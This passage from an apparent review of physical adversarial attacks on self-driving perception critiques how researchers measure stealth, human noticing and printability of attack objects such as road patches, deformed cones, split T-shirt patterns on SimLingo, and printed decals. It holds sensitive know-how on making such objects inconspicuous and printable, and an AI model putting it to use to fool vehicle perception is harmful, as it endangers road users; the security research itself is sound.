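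L*p* distances can also overstate how visible a change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that moving a whole picture slightly to one side produces a large distance, though people see hardly any difference.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is an attempt to do better. The "patch" in the name is a small area of an image, not an adversarial patch. LPIPS runs both images through a trained neural network and compares their features, which are the numbers in the network's inner layers that represent edges, textures and shapes. Identical images score 0, and the score rises as their features diverge.

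### What stealth costs in effectiveness

Making an attack object less noticeable requires restricting the optimiser, which usually weakens the attack. Sato and colleagues added a penalty to the optimiser's objective for every change to the patch, a technique called regularization. Cao and colleagues limited how far the optimiser could move each vertex of the cone, which is a corner of the small triangles that make up its digital shape. Both teams tested digitally, Sato's on the lane-detection network in OpenPilot 0.7.0 and Cao's on the camera and LiDAR models in Apollo 5.5.

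| Object and restriction | Attack success rate (scenarios) | Average L2 change | Another score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road patch, strong penalty | 97.5% | 0.045 | L∞ 0.201 |
| Road patch, medium penalty | 100% | 0.066 | L∞ 0.200 |
| Road patch, weak penalty | 100% | 0.109 | L∞ 0.200 |
| Cone, vertex limit 2 cm | 100% | 3.28 cm | LPIPS 0.06 |
| Cone, vertex limit 1 cm | 93% | 1.51 cm | LPIPS 0.05 |
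| Cone, vertex limit 0.5 cm | 76% | 0.54 cm | LPIPS 0.05 |

Making the road patch stealthier barely weakened the attack. The strong penalty reduced the L2 change by nearly 60% compared with the weak one, and the attack succeeded in only two fewer scenarios out of 80. The average time to success rose from 0.886 to 0.903 seconds. The attack didn't break down at any of the three settings, so the results don't show how faint the pattern could become before it does.

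Tightening the stealth limit weakened the cone attack more than the patch attack. The cone's limit applies separately to each of the three directions in space, so a 2 cm limit lets a vertex move up to about 3.5 cm. Vertices moved 3.28 cm on average, which means the optimiser used nearly all the movement it had. Cutting the limit to a quarter made the attack fail in 24 of 100 scenarios. These results don't show that the patch is stealthier, because there is no common scale for comparing a fractional change in the brightness of asphalt with a change of some centimetres in the shape of a cone.

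The last column shows why a paper that reported only L∞ and LPIPS would show no trade-off. L∞ is practically the same for all three road patches, probably because the cap on brightness fixes the value of the brightest pixel. LPIPS barely changes when the cone's permitted deformation shrinks by three-quarters.

Cao and colleagues also deformed cones at random. The random cones had almost the same average L2 change as the optimised ones (3.35 cm), but their L∞ was 10.3 cm, five times that of the optimised cones. The random cones fooled the system in only 8% of scenarios. Cones with nearly the same L2 score can therefore differ in both effectiveness and appearance.

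### Whether a score can replace an observer

A pixel-distance score can show that a faint enough digital change will probably go unnoticed. Sen and colleagues' participants needed a median of 9.5 levels to notice an equal shift in every colour value of a panda picture, so they would very likely miss a shift of 2 levels. Changes to objects on the road are much larger. An L∞ of 0.200 on the road patch corresponds to 51 levels out of 255, whereas participants noticed altered rectangles in the cat picture at medians of 12 and 35 levels, depending on the rectangle's size. Sato and colleagues describe the white pattern on the weakest-penalty patch as dense and prominent. Drivers can evidently see such a patch, so it is stealthy only if they find it plausible or don't react to it.

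L*p* distances and LPIPS measure neither of these, because they compare an image with its original, which a driver has never seen. A driver compares the patch with other road repairs. Streaks of dirt and a painted slogan could be the same distance from clean asphalt, but drivers would react to them very differently.

Cao and colleagues nevertheless used LPIPS in this way. Their objects had an average score of 0.10, which they compared with scores for restored photographs that people generally cannot tell from the originals. Under the same 2 cm limit, a toy car scored as low as 0.02, while a bench scored 0.20. They also calculated the score over a whole driving scene, most of which is identical in the two images, so the result probably depends partly on how much of the scene the object fills.

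Li and colleagues tested such scores against human ratings of naturalness. They used 2,688 simulated images of cars, most of them with adversarial paintwork, and calculated rank correlations, where 1 means that a score puts the images in the same order as people do and 0 means no relation. The best existing score was SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and local structure, at 0.46. LPIPS reached only 0.11. On 504 real photographs, SSIM fell to 0.36 and LPIPS to −0.27. Because the LPIPS correlation changed sign between the two sets of images, LPIPS can't support a claim about how natural an image looks to people. Li and colleagues advise against using either score as an indicator of naturalness for physical attacks.

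Network features do badly here, perhaps because an adversarial pattern is designed to disturb them and so may disturb the score too. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, people found an adversarial pattern and a set of random dots equally noticeable, but the pattern's feature distance was 13.6 and the dots' was 1.8. The experiment used the last layer of an image classifier rather than LPIPS, but both methods compare images by their network features. Li and colleagues trained their own network on the human ratings. It reached 0.75 on the simulated images but only 0.43 on the photographs, so even a purpose-built score is a rough guide outside its training images.

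The scores are useful for ranking versions of one object under the same conditions. L2 ranked the three road patches in the same order as the drivers in Sato and colleagues' survey. This agreement needs checking each time, because *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that the images people picked as most similar could differ from those with the smallest L1 distance. Such checks were rare at the time. Of the 32 papers that Sen and colleagues surveyed, 27 used L*p* distances, and half of those did so because earlier papers had.

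### Half a flower on each shirt

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that is hard to score by any of these methods. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and split the picture between two pedestrians' T-shirts. One pedestrian walks slightly behind the other so that the halves line up from the camera's viewpoint, and both keep pace with the car as it nears a junction. They tested the attack in the CARLA simulator on SimLingo, an open-source driving agent built on a language model.

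The researchers present the attack as especially stealthy because the shirts "do not even trigger the attack if considered in isolation". Their results only partly support this. A single pedestrian wearing the whole picture never stopped the car in ten runs. But when two pedestrians walked together and only one wore half of the pattern, the car still stopped in three of ten runs with the left half and two of ten with the right.

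| Shirts on two walking pedestrians | Runs in which the car stopped for a supposed stop sign |
|---|---|
| Both halves of the adversarial flower | 5 of 10 |
| Left half only | 3 of 10 |
| Right half only | 2 of 10 |
| Both halves of the unaltered flower | 3 of 10 |
| Plain shirts | 1 of 10 |

These differences are uncertain because each condition had only ten runs. Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, gives about 0.14 for the adversarial flower versus plain shirts and 0.65 for the adversarial versus the unaltered flower. The hidden pattern clearly worked on YOLOv5, the detector the researchers used to design it, which classified the adversarial flower as a stop sign in 32.57% of images and the unaltered one in 0.66%. It is unclear whether the pattern added to the flower's effect on the driving agent.

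The researchers kept the pattern close to the original flower by penalising the L2 distance between them, and they did not ask anyone what the shirts looked like. A low distance would at most suggest that each shirt appears to have a flower print. It does not measure the parts of the attack most likely to arouse suspicion, since two people have to hold a fixed formation and match the speed of a passing car. A bystander might find that odd even if the shirts were perfect. The driver, sitting near the camera, would see a whole flower across the two people, but might expect the car to slow for pedestrians near a junction and so have no reason to intervene. A road crew would find nothing to remove after the two people had walked away.

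The unaltered flower is even harder to fit into a scoring scheme. The car stopped for it in three runs out of ten, even though its L2 distance from the disguise picture is zero and the shirts had no adversarial pattern for a person or a patch detector to find.

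## Studies that ask people what they notice

Image scores cannot show whether people will notice an attack object or do anything about it, so researchers have to ask people. Of the 20 papers in Li and colleagues' survey that called their attack natural or stealthy, only five tested the claim on people, and they used very different methods. Researchers have surveyed people about the road patch, the traffic cone and the pictures that software mistakes for stop signs. All three sets of results seem to favour the attacker, but the surveys asked different questions and compared the attacks with different things.

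### Three surveys

Sato and colleagues recruited 100 people with driving experience through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Their average age was 32, and 79% had used at least one lane-centering system. After watching demonstration videos of the technology, participants imagined driving with it on and looked at still frames from the driver's seat. The frames showed the view 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 second before the car would reach the edge of its lane. For each frame, participants said whether they would take over driving to avoid danger. All the frames came from one drive on a local road. Some contained one of three adversarial patches with a dirt pattern, and others contained a clean patch.

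More participants chose to take over as the patch got closer. With the most visible pattern, fewer than 20% would have taken over at 3 and 2.5 seconds, and fewer than 25% at 1 second. With the two fainter patterns, the rate at 3 and 2.5 seconds was below 15%, about the same as for the clean patch. The 2.5-second frame matters most because the researchers allow a driver 2.5 seconds to react. They conclude that the fainter patches look "as innocent as normal clean road patches".

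Cao and colleagues showed 105 people with driving experience, also on Mechanical Turk, four red traffic cones: an ordinary one, the adversarial one and two ordinary cones with broken shapes. Each cone was drawn into two photographs of real roads, once near the car and once far away. Participants said whether the red object was a valid traffic cone and which cone, if any, had the most anomalous shape. About 60% accepted the adversarial cone as valid, and about 60% accepted the ordinary one. Fewer accepted the broken cones. Participants picked the adversarial cone as the most anomalous less often than any of the others.

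Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether a picture contained a real sign and whether it was likely in daily life. The second question does not use the words "adversarial" and "malicious", which might have made participants suspicious. Participants also saw genuine stop signs, which 90% recognised as real, compared with 21% for the new attack pictures.

| | Road patch | Traffic cone | Sign picture |
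|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 105 | 121 |
| Material | Frames from one recorded drive | Cones drawn into two road photographs | Genuine signs and attack pictures |
| Question | Would you take over? | Is this a valid cone? Which is the most anomalous? | Is there a real sign? Is this likely in daily life? |
| Comparison | Clean patch | Ordinary and broken cones | Genuine sign, for the first question only |
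| Result for the attack | Under 15% or under 25% take over, depending on the pattern | About 60% accept it | 21% see a sign; 41% find it likely |

Only the road patch survey includes a question about what people would do. The cone survey measures whether people find an object plausible, and a driver who finds a cone plausible may still brake for it. The cone result is more relevant to a robotaxi, where the attacker mainly needs passers-by and road workers to leave the cone alone.

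### What the comparisons show

The total take-over rate matters much more for practicality than its difference from the rate for a clean patch, because a driver who takes over because of the patch itself stops the attack just as well as one alarmed by the dirt pattern. Comparing the adversarial patch with a clean one shows whether the pattern makes drivers more suspicious of a patch, but the road had no patch before the attack. For frames of the road without a patch, the take-over rate was zero by design, because the researchers accepted only people who would not take over there. Adding a clean patch raised the rate to somewhere below 15%, though some of this increase may be noise, since people who answer "no" to one set of pictures may answer "yes" to a very similar set.

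The published design also has no frame with an obvious hazard, such as a fallen tree, to check that participants were paying attention. A participant who clicked "no" every time would have passed the screening and lowered every take-over rate. *IAP* (2025), which tests nearly invisible patches in digital images, avoids this problem. Its 28 participants saw pairs of images and tried to say which image, if either, was adversarial. They identified the new patches in 4.2% of cases and those of an older method in 94.5%. Their success with the older patches shows that they were paying attention and could do the task, which makes the 4.2% figure more convincing.

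The broken cones serve a similar purpose in Cao and colleagues' survey. Participants accepted them less often than the other two, so the question can detect at least some differences in shape. But the ordinary cone is a weak control, because about 40% of participants said it wasn't a valid cone. The researchers suggest that the colours and shading of the drawn cones didn't match the photographs. If so, many participants were judging the quality of the drawing, which can hide a real difference between the shapes.

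Suppose that on a real road 95% of people would accept the ordinary cone and 80% the adversarial one, but that 37% of survey participants reject any cone because it is poorly drawn. The acceptance rates in the survey would be 0.63 × 0.95 ≈ 60% and 0.63 × 0.80 ≈ 50%. The difference would shrink from 15 points to about 10, which is hard to detect with 105 participants.

The question about the most anomalous cone is better in this respect, because all four cones have the same drawing flaws. But an obviously broken cone attracts most of the votes, so a slightly odd one may get few even if people would notice its oddness beside an ordinary cone. The result still mildly favours the attack, because participants picked the ordinary cone more often than the adversarial one, and both were shown with the same other cones. Asking people to compare only these two would have tested directly whether the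 adversarial cone looks odder.

Ma and colleagues report how many people recognised a genuine stop sign, but not how people answered the daily-life question for a genuine sign or an ordinary advertisement. Without that baseline, it is hard to say whether 41% is low. If 95% found an ordinary poster likely, the attack pictures would look distinctly strange, but if only 50% did, perhaps because people find any isolated picture a little odd, they would look nearly normal.

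Some of the 21% who saw a real sign may also have been guessing or answering generously. In a separate test with 100 people, Ma and colleagues told their image generator to leave out particular features of a stop sign. Participants recognised a stop sign in 37% of images without the usual pattern, 19% of those without the text, and 16% of those generated without any of the listed features. A rate of zero was therefore probably never attainable, although the 16% can't be subtracted from the 21% because the two tests used different pictures.

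### Margins of error

For a percentage *p* among *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 60% of 105 people, this gives a margin of about 9 percentage points, so the true acceptance rate of the cone could reasonably be anywhere from 51% to 69%. For 15% of 100 people the margin is about 7 points, and for 41% of 121 people it is about 9. These margins cover only chance variation in who was sampled. They assume the participants are a random sample of the people of interest, which volunteers on a website are not.

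The difference between two percentages is less certain than either percentage alone. If separate groups of 105 people had judged the ordinary and the adversarial cone and 60% had accepted each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points, so the true acceptance rate for the adversarial cone could be up to about 13 points lower or higher than for the ordinary one. If two patches each had a take-over rate of 15% in separate groups of 100, the margin would be about 10 points.

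The same people seem to have judged all the versions, which usually makes a comparison more precise. The margin of error then depends on how many people changed their answer from one version to the other. If ten of the 100 drivers did so, five in each direction, the margin would fall to about 6 points. The published percentages do not show this number, so readers cannot calculate the actual margin.

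Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that no difference exists. Suppose an adversarial patch raised the take-over rate from 15% to 25%. A study with 100 people in each of two groups would find a statistically significant difference only a little over 40% of the time, and would otherwise report that drivers reacted to the two patches the same way.

To show that two objects are practically equivalent, researchers must choose in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. If the limit is 5 percentage points and the true rate is 15% for both patches, they need roughly 870 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. With a limit of 10 points, they need about 220. For the cone, where the rates are near 60%, they need about 1,650 and 410. They would need fewer people if everyone judged both versions,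 but 100 would probably still be too few for the 5-point limit.

This undermines the claim that the fainter patches look as harmless as clean ones, but it hardly affects the more important claim that most drivers would not intervene. Even if the take-over rate for the most visible patch were 25% and the full margin of error were added to it, about two-thirds of drivers would still let the car steer itself. The gap between 41% for Ma and colleagues' pictures and 18% for the text-free version of the earlier attack NDD is also too large to be explained by sampling error. The three surveys are large enough to support these broad conclusions. Their more serious weaknesses are who answered and how closely the task resembled driving.

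### Who answers and what they know

In their workshop paper, Sato and colleagues acknowledge that online workers may not represent normal drivers and that their screening may have introduced bias. They excluded anyone who wanted to take over on an ordinary stretch of road, both to remove people who gave random answers and because the attack targets drivers who like to use lane centering.

The effect of the screening depends on how many people it removed, which neither paper reports. Suppose 125 people had applied and 25 had wanted to take over on the empty road. If 15 of the remaining 100 took over when they saw the patch, the reported rate would be 15%, but among all 125 applicants it would be 32%. The lower figure is right for habitual users of lane centering but not for drivers in general, because the excluded people would seldom have the system on. Sato and colleagues add that the results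 may change as these systems spread.

*From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of driving-system failures that the car does not announce, set stricter conditions for participants. All 48 had held a licence for at least two years and driven at least 5,000 kilometres in the previous year. They also owned a car with automated driving features or said they were familiar with such features. Participants were therefore more likely to know what supervising such a system is like. But the oldest was 42 and the average age was under 28, so the study provides little evidence about older drivers.

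IAP's participants were much less representative of the public. All had a background in machine learning, and 82% were familiar with adversarial examples. Such people should be better than most at spotting a suspicious pattern, so their failure to find the new patches is stronger evidence than a random group's failure would be. But they compared two images side by side, and people on a road can't compare a sign with an unaltered copy.

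Participants also look differently at a scene once they know what the study is about. Sato and colleagues described their survey as one about drivers' decisions on different road surfaces, including patches and scratches, and did not mention security. This concealed the attack but drew attention to the road surface, which a driver might otherwise have ignored. Each participant also answered the same question about a series of similar frames, and repetition can make people suspicious. In *IAP*, some participants called both images adversarial even when one was clean, which the researchers attribute to suspicion building up over the trials.

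*FlyTrap* (2025) tested whether people notice an attack object without telling them beforehand to look for it. The attack targets camera systems that follow a moving target, not cars, and the object is a patterned umbrella. The researchers showed 200 people a video of a crowd on a day without sun, then asked whether they had noticed someone holding an umbrella. 58% had not, 32.5% had noticed but paid little attention, and 9.5% had paid special attention. The main reason people gave for noticing was that nobody else in the crowd had an umbrella, which is unrelated to the pattern on it.

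Asking people afterwards what they noticed measures whether an object attracts attention by itself. A survey that points to a cone and asks whether it is valid measures only what people think once they are looking at it. Asking afterwards works only once per person, because after the first question people know what to look for. They may also forget things they saw, particularly if they thought them unimportant at the time.

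### Ratings and eye movements

Li and colleagues checked image scores against human ratings from a much larger study, for which they recruited 126 people on a university campus, with an average age of 22. The participants judged 2,688 simulated images of cars, which covered five published attacks, a clean car and a car with harmless painting, each from several distances and angles and in different light. They looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while a device tracked their eyes, then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Each person rated 320 images, giving about 15 ratings per image.

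The clean cars scored 3.93 on average, and the most natural-looking attack scored 2.77. Two of the attacks that their designers had claimed looked more natural than others scored below 2.77. The clean cars' score shows that simulated pictures look somewhat unnatural even without an attack, as the drawn cones did. But here the clean cars scored clearly higher than every attack, so the scale could still show a difference.

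People rated cars higher from further away and in brighter light, and better viewing conditions raised ratings by up to 35%. The conditions also affected some attacks more than others. The UPC attack looked more natural than the AdvCam attack overall, but less natural at a distance of 10 metres and at some viewing angles. A researcher who compares two attacks under a single set of viewing conditions can therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which is stealthier. The choice between two backgrounds made no significant difference. However, the road patch survey used only one drive and the cone survey only two photographs, so the light and viewing angle may have affected their results.

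The eye tracker showed that people rated an attack as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated and when they looked more at the car. This suggests that a strange pattern holds people's attention, but the correlation could also arise because people who had already decided a car looked strange kept examining it. The DAS attack was designed to evade human attention, but Li and colleagues found no sign that people looked at it differently from the other attacks.

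Eye tracking is valuable because it does not depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. But participants in this study knew they would rate each picture and had nothing else to do for 2.5 seconds, while a driver also has to watch mirrors, traffic and pedestrians. The ratings also do not show whether anyone would have acted. People might give a garishly painted car 2 out of 5 and drive past it without reacting.

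### From pictures to driving

Looking at still pictures differs from driving in ways that could push the results in either direction. Participants can study a frame for as long as they like, and the question about danger prompts them to look for it. Both make a take-over more likely than on the road. But saying "no" in a survey has no consequences, and a small picture on a screen may not show details that a driver would see through the windscreen. Sato and colleagues think real take-over rates would be lower than theirs, arguing that highway patches are much further away when the driver has to decide and that digitally inserted patches look less natural than real ones. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is supported by measurements.

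The survey also stops just before the car begins to swerve, so it measures only whether drivers take over because of what they see ahead. To the objection that a noisy-looking patch might make drivers more alert and quicker to react once the swerve begins, Sato and colleagues reply that the attack needs only about a second to succeed after it takes effect. Moving the hands and turning the wheel takes 0.75 seconds, which leaves 0.25 seconds to perceive the problem instead of the usual 1.75. This is a good reply if the driver waits for the car to move, but a driver who already distrusts the road surface may have both hands on the wheel by then, which would shorten the physical reaction too.

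Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study based on Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working. The road patch allows far less time. The result suggests that many drivers do not react quickly even when something has plainly gone wrong. But the other 60% did prevent the crash, so an attack slower than the road patch would fail against many drivers.

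Videos are a compromise between pictures and a driving simulator. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a canopy with slits that let sunlight cast bright strips on the road, which lane-detection software mistakes for lane lines. In the paper's 2026 version, participants watched videos of simulated drives with and without the strips and reported anything abnormal. They missed the strips in 85% of wet-road trials and 80% of clear-weather trials. In clear-weather trials without the strips, they reported nothing 86% of the time.

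The videos without an attack are important because some people report abnormalities whatever they see. On the clear day, participants reported something in 20% of attack trials and 14% of the others. Psychologists often summarise such a pair of numbers with the sensitivity index

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A value of 0 means that people cannot tell the two cases apart at all. Here *d′* is about 0.24, which is very low. It probably understates the difference somewhat, because a report in an attack video counted only while the strips were visible, whereas a report at any time in an ordinary video counted as a false alarm.

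Participants also had more time to inspect the road, and fewer distractions, than drivers normally have, because the cars in the attack videos travelled at only about 8 to 10 km/h and the roads had no other traffic or pedestrians. Many still missed the strips, which is good evidence that the strips are inconspicuous. The researchers limit this claim to the pattern that drivers see. They do not suggest that the canopy itself is hidden, and people nearby might well notice it.

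Researchers can observe what drivers do only in a simulator with controls or in a real car. The best example comes from aviation. *Safety vs. Security* (2019) put 30 pilots who were or had been qualified on the Airbus A320 in a flight simulator. After one flight to get used to the controls, each pilot flew three more, with an attack in each. The pilots knew that the study was about cyberattacks but not what would happen or when. The researchers recorded how they flew and interviewed them after the attacks about trust, workload and safety. They could then compare what the pilots did with what they said, which is not possible with any of the three surveys of attack objects.

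Similar experiments with drivers mostly examine how to help people cope with an attack. In *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, Parker, Zhang and colleagues put drivers in unexpected situations caused by a cyberattack and tested whether training or warning messages changed their responses. *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks* compared trained drivers with drivers given placebo training. The trained drivers looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily. The placebo group was useful because any training might make people more alert. Neither experiment measured whether drivers notice an adversarial object at the roadside.

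Work on adversarial objects is at an earlier stage. Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, asked whether drivers can detect such attacks and what they expect the car to do next. The second question matters because a driver may see a strange sign without realising that it could affect the car. Their study was an online survey of 100 people, so the limits of stated answers apply here too. Li, Gao and colleagues, in *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, used a driving simulator at Level 3 and varied the type of attack, the reliability of the system and whether the car explained what was happening. In their preliminary results, the explanations seemed to help with some attacks more than others. At Level 3 the driver need not watch the road, so the experiment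 is more informative about taking over on request than about spotting an object unprompted.

Some researchers replace the driver with a computer model. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) uses fixed rules and thresholds to decide when a simulated driver reacts, and tries several reaction times. The researchers warn that such rules may not represent real behaviour in an emergency. Such a model can show what happens if a driver brakes after a given delay, but researchers need experiments with people to find out how many drivers would brake at all.

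### What an adequate study would include

A convincing study of drivers would recruit people who regularly use the driving function, give them an ordinary trip to complete in a simulator, and say nothing about strange objects. Each person would encounter the adversarial object at most once, because it would only be a surprise the first time. Other participants would encounter an ordinary object in the same place, no object at all, or an obvious hazard that shows whether they are paying attention. The researchers would record eye movements, braking and steering, and wait until after the drive to ask what people had noticed. They would also check beforehand that nearly everyone accepts the ordinary object as normal, so that poor graphics don't spoil the comparison, as they may have done with the cone.

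A study would have to test the same version of the object that fools the car, at the same size and brightness. If an attacker would use the road patch as eight separate pieces, the study would have to test it in that form. It would also need several viewing angles and lighting conditions, since these changed the ratings in Li and colleagues' benchmark.

In a simulator study with 48 participants, a take-over rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and dividing the participants among four conditions leaves 12 in each. A study of this size could show whether most drivers intervene or hardly any do, but it could not establish that two objects are equivalent. It would be sensible to use videos and several hundred online participants for fine comparisons between objects, and a simulator to test whether online answers predict what drivers do. If they do, later studies can rely on the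 cheaper online method with more confidence.

Pedestrians, residents and road workers need a separate test. A simple study could show participants photographs taken from the pavement and ask what they would do. It would be better to leave a harmless look-alike in place, with the road authority's permission, and record how long it stays there.

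## Whether the attack object can be manufactured

An attack pattern or shape starts as a computer file, which the attacker has to turn into a physical object. Printability is whether, and how easily, a printer or 3D printer can produce the designed colours or shape. Physical reproducibility is broader, because it also requires the attack to still affect the software once the object has been made and a real sensor has captured it. The main difficulty is colour for patches, posters and stickers, and shape for objects such as the traffic cone.

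### Colours a printer cannot make

A screen makes colours by adding light. Red and green light together make yellow, and red, green and blue at full strength make white, according to the glossary of X-Rite, a colour-measurement company. Ink makes colours by absorbing part of the light that falls on the paper. To print green, a printer combines cyan ink, which absorbs red light, with yellow ink, which absorbs blue. Real inks also absorb some green, so the print looks duller than the screen. No part of a print can be brighter than the bare paper, and even black ink reflects a little light.

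A printer's gamut is the range of colours it can produce. An optimiser that works on pixel values will use colours outside this gamut unless something in its objective discourages them. The printing software then replaces each of these colours with one at the edge of the gamut, so two shades that the neural network would have distinguished may print as the same colour.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) measured such errors in *Accessorize to a Crime*, a study of attacks on face recognition using patterned glasses frames. In digital tests, they could also fool the network by changing the pixels of the whole face by an average of only 1.7 levels out of 255. But when they printed and scanned a pattern, its pixels were off by an average of 22.9 levels. A change as faint as 1.7 levels would be lost in the printing error, so success rates for faint digital changes are poor evidence that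 a printed object would work. The largest change in the dirty-road patch, about 51 levels, is only a little over twice this error, although the error is probably smaller for greys than for strong colours.

### The non-printability score

Sharif and colleagues added a penalty to the optimiser's objective to keep it away from colours that do not print. For a pixel *p̂* and a set *P* of printable colours, the non-printability score is the product of the distances from the pixel to every colour in the set:

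NPS(*p̂*) = ∏ |*p̂* − *p*|, over all *p* in *P*

The score of a whole pattern is the sum of its pixels' scores. If a pixel exactly matches any printable colour, one of the distances is zero, so the product is also zero.

Many later papers count only the distance to the nearest printable colour. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used this version for a patch of about 40 by 40 centimetres that hides a person from the detector YOLOv2:

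*L*nps = Σ min |*p* − *c*|, where the minimum is over all printable colours *c* and the sum is over all pixels *p*

Suppose a printer could make only three greys, with brightness 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Desired grey | Product of distances | Distance to nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 = 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045 | 0.1 |

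The greys 0.6 and 1.0 are equally hard to print, since each is 0.1 away from the closest available shade, but the product gives 1.0 three times the score of 0.6 because it also counts distances to shades the printer would never substitute. The product also shrinks as the list of printable colours grows. A pixel at a distance of 0.5 from each of 30 colours is far from all of them, yet its score is 0.5³⁰, or about one billionth. Using only the distance to the nearest colour avoids both problems.

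Several other versions of the score are in use. The supplement to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) applies the product to road signs but sums it over the distinct colours in the pattern, so a colour that fills half a sticker counts no more than one in a single pixel. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) uses squared distances to the nearest colour and credits this formula to Sharif and colleagues, although theirs is the product. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) divides by the number of pixels. A non-printability score is therefore useful for comparing patterns within one study, but a reader cannot interpret a score of 0.02 without knowing the formula and the list of colours behind it.

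A low score does not guarantee an accurate print either. The score is one term in a weighted sum, so the optimiser can keep an unprintable colour if it helps the attack enough. Sharif and colleagues found that a weight of 0.25 worked, but the amount of computation required kept them from trying many alternatives.

### Total variation

Even if every colour is printable, a camera may not capture a pattern in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Sharif and colleagues therefore also penalised total variation, which measures how much the colour changes from each pixel to the next:

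TV = Σ √((*r*ᵢ,ⱼ − *r*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (*r*ᵢ,ⱼ − *r*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

Here *r*ᵢ,ⱼ is the pixel in row *i* and column *j*. For a single row of pixels, the formula reduces to the sum of the differences between neighbours.

| Row of four pixels | Total variation |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 1.8 |

The last two rows contain the same greys, so their non-printability scores are identical, but the alternating row has three times the total variation. From a distance, a camera would blend that row's pixels into a uniform 0.5. The second row has the same total variation as the gradual first row, so the total-variation penalty discourages speckle but still allows a clean edge.

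A low total variation may also make a pattern look more natural, since real surfaces tend to consist of patches of similar colour. Sharif and colleagues wanted it for both stealthiness and manufacture, which in this case benefit from the same design.

### Measuring what the printer does

The quality of a list of printable colours depends on its source. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the RGB colours, photographed it, and obtained more than 10,000 distinct colours. They reduced these to 30 to keep the calculation manageable.

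They also used the palette to correct the printer's errors. If *m*(*p*) is the colour printed when the file specifies *p*, they chose the *p̃* that minimises |*p* − *m*(*p̃*)|. Suppose a printer makes everything too dark, so that a brightness of 0.5 prints as 0.42 and 0.6 prints as 0.5. To get 0.5 on paper, the file should specify 0.6. The correction helps with colours that the printer can make but renders wrongly. For a colour outside the printer's gamut, it can only find the closest substitute. It also depends on the camera and lighting used to photograph the palette, and an attacker can't control a passing car's camera or the lighting when the car passes.

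*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, September 2026) examines how the limited gamut affects an attack. The decals go on top of a vehicle and are meant to stop software from recognising it in aerial images. The researchers printed and scanned a chart of 216 evenly spaced colours. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4 on CIEDE2000, a scale on which people can barely see a difference of about 1. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid.

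They then optimised two decals with the same 17 settings. One could use the evenly spaced screen colours, and the other could use only colours from the measured chart. They repeated each optimisation three times and tested the resulting decals in simulated images against 11 models, one of them with three text prompts. The table gives the attack success rate for some of these models, as a share of the images in which the model found the vehicle when it had no decal. The benign control is an ordinary cargo marking of the same size.

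| Model | Screen colours | Measured printer colours | Benign control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 65.5% | 77.5% | 17.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 10.6% | 14.7% | 0.1% |
| CLIPSeg, prompt "a car" | 55.3% | 43.4% | 32.6% |
| YOLOv8n | 6.2% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

The decal limited to printable colours was more effective than the unrestricted one against three models that label every pixel (DeepLabv3, SegFormer-B0 and one other), although fewer colours would be expected to weaken the attack. For each of these models, the worst of the printable decal's three runs beat the unrestricted decal's best. The printable decal was less effective against CLIPSeg and two of the four object detectors. The DeepLabv3 result covers only the 27% of vehicle images in which the model detected the vehicle without a decal. Most of the apparent success against the object detectors came from having any decal on the vehicle,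 an effect that can't be identified without a benign control.

Shrestha and colleagues suspected that printable colours help because they are duller or fewer. Tests of eleven more decals on SegFormer-B0 supported neither explanation. Doubling the vividness of the printer's colours changed the success rate only from 15.1% to 14.2%, and varying the number of colours from 3 to 32 produced no trend. But three random sets with the same number of colours and nearly the same lightness and vividness, differing mainly in hue, gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. The particular colours a printer can make seem to matter more than their number. A non-printability score cannot capture this, because it measures distance from printable colours, not how useful those colours are to the attack.

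The researchers present their method as a departure from scores based on a fixed palette. This is unfair to Sharif and colleagues, who did photograph a printed palette. The real advances are replacing the penalty with a strict limit and comparing two otherwise identical decals. The findings about particular models may not apply to a car's view of a road sign, but the loss of colour happens in the printer and would affect a sign just as much.

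### Printing a shape

The adversarial traffic cone avoids the colour problem, because Cao and colleagues changed only its shape. They deliberately left the colours alone, partly because printing altered colours accurately is difficult. The digital cone is a mesh of small triangles, and the researchers used two tests of whether a 3D printer could make it at all and two measures of how hard that would be:

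- PreForm, a commercial program, checks whether its maker's printing service can print a mesh.
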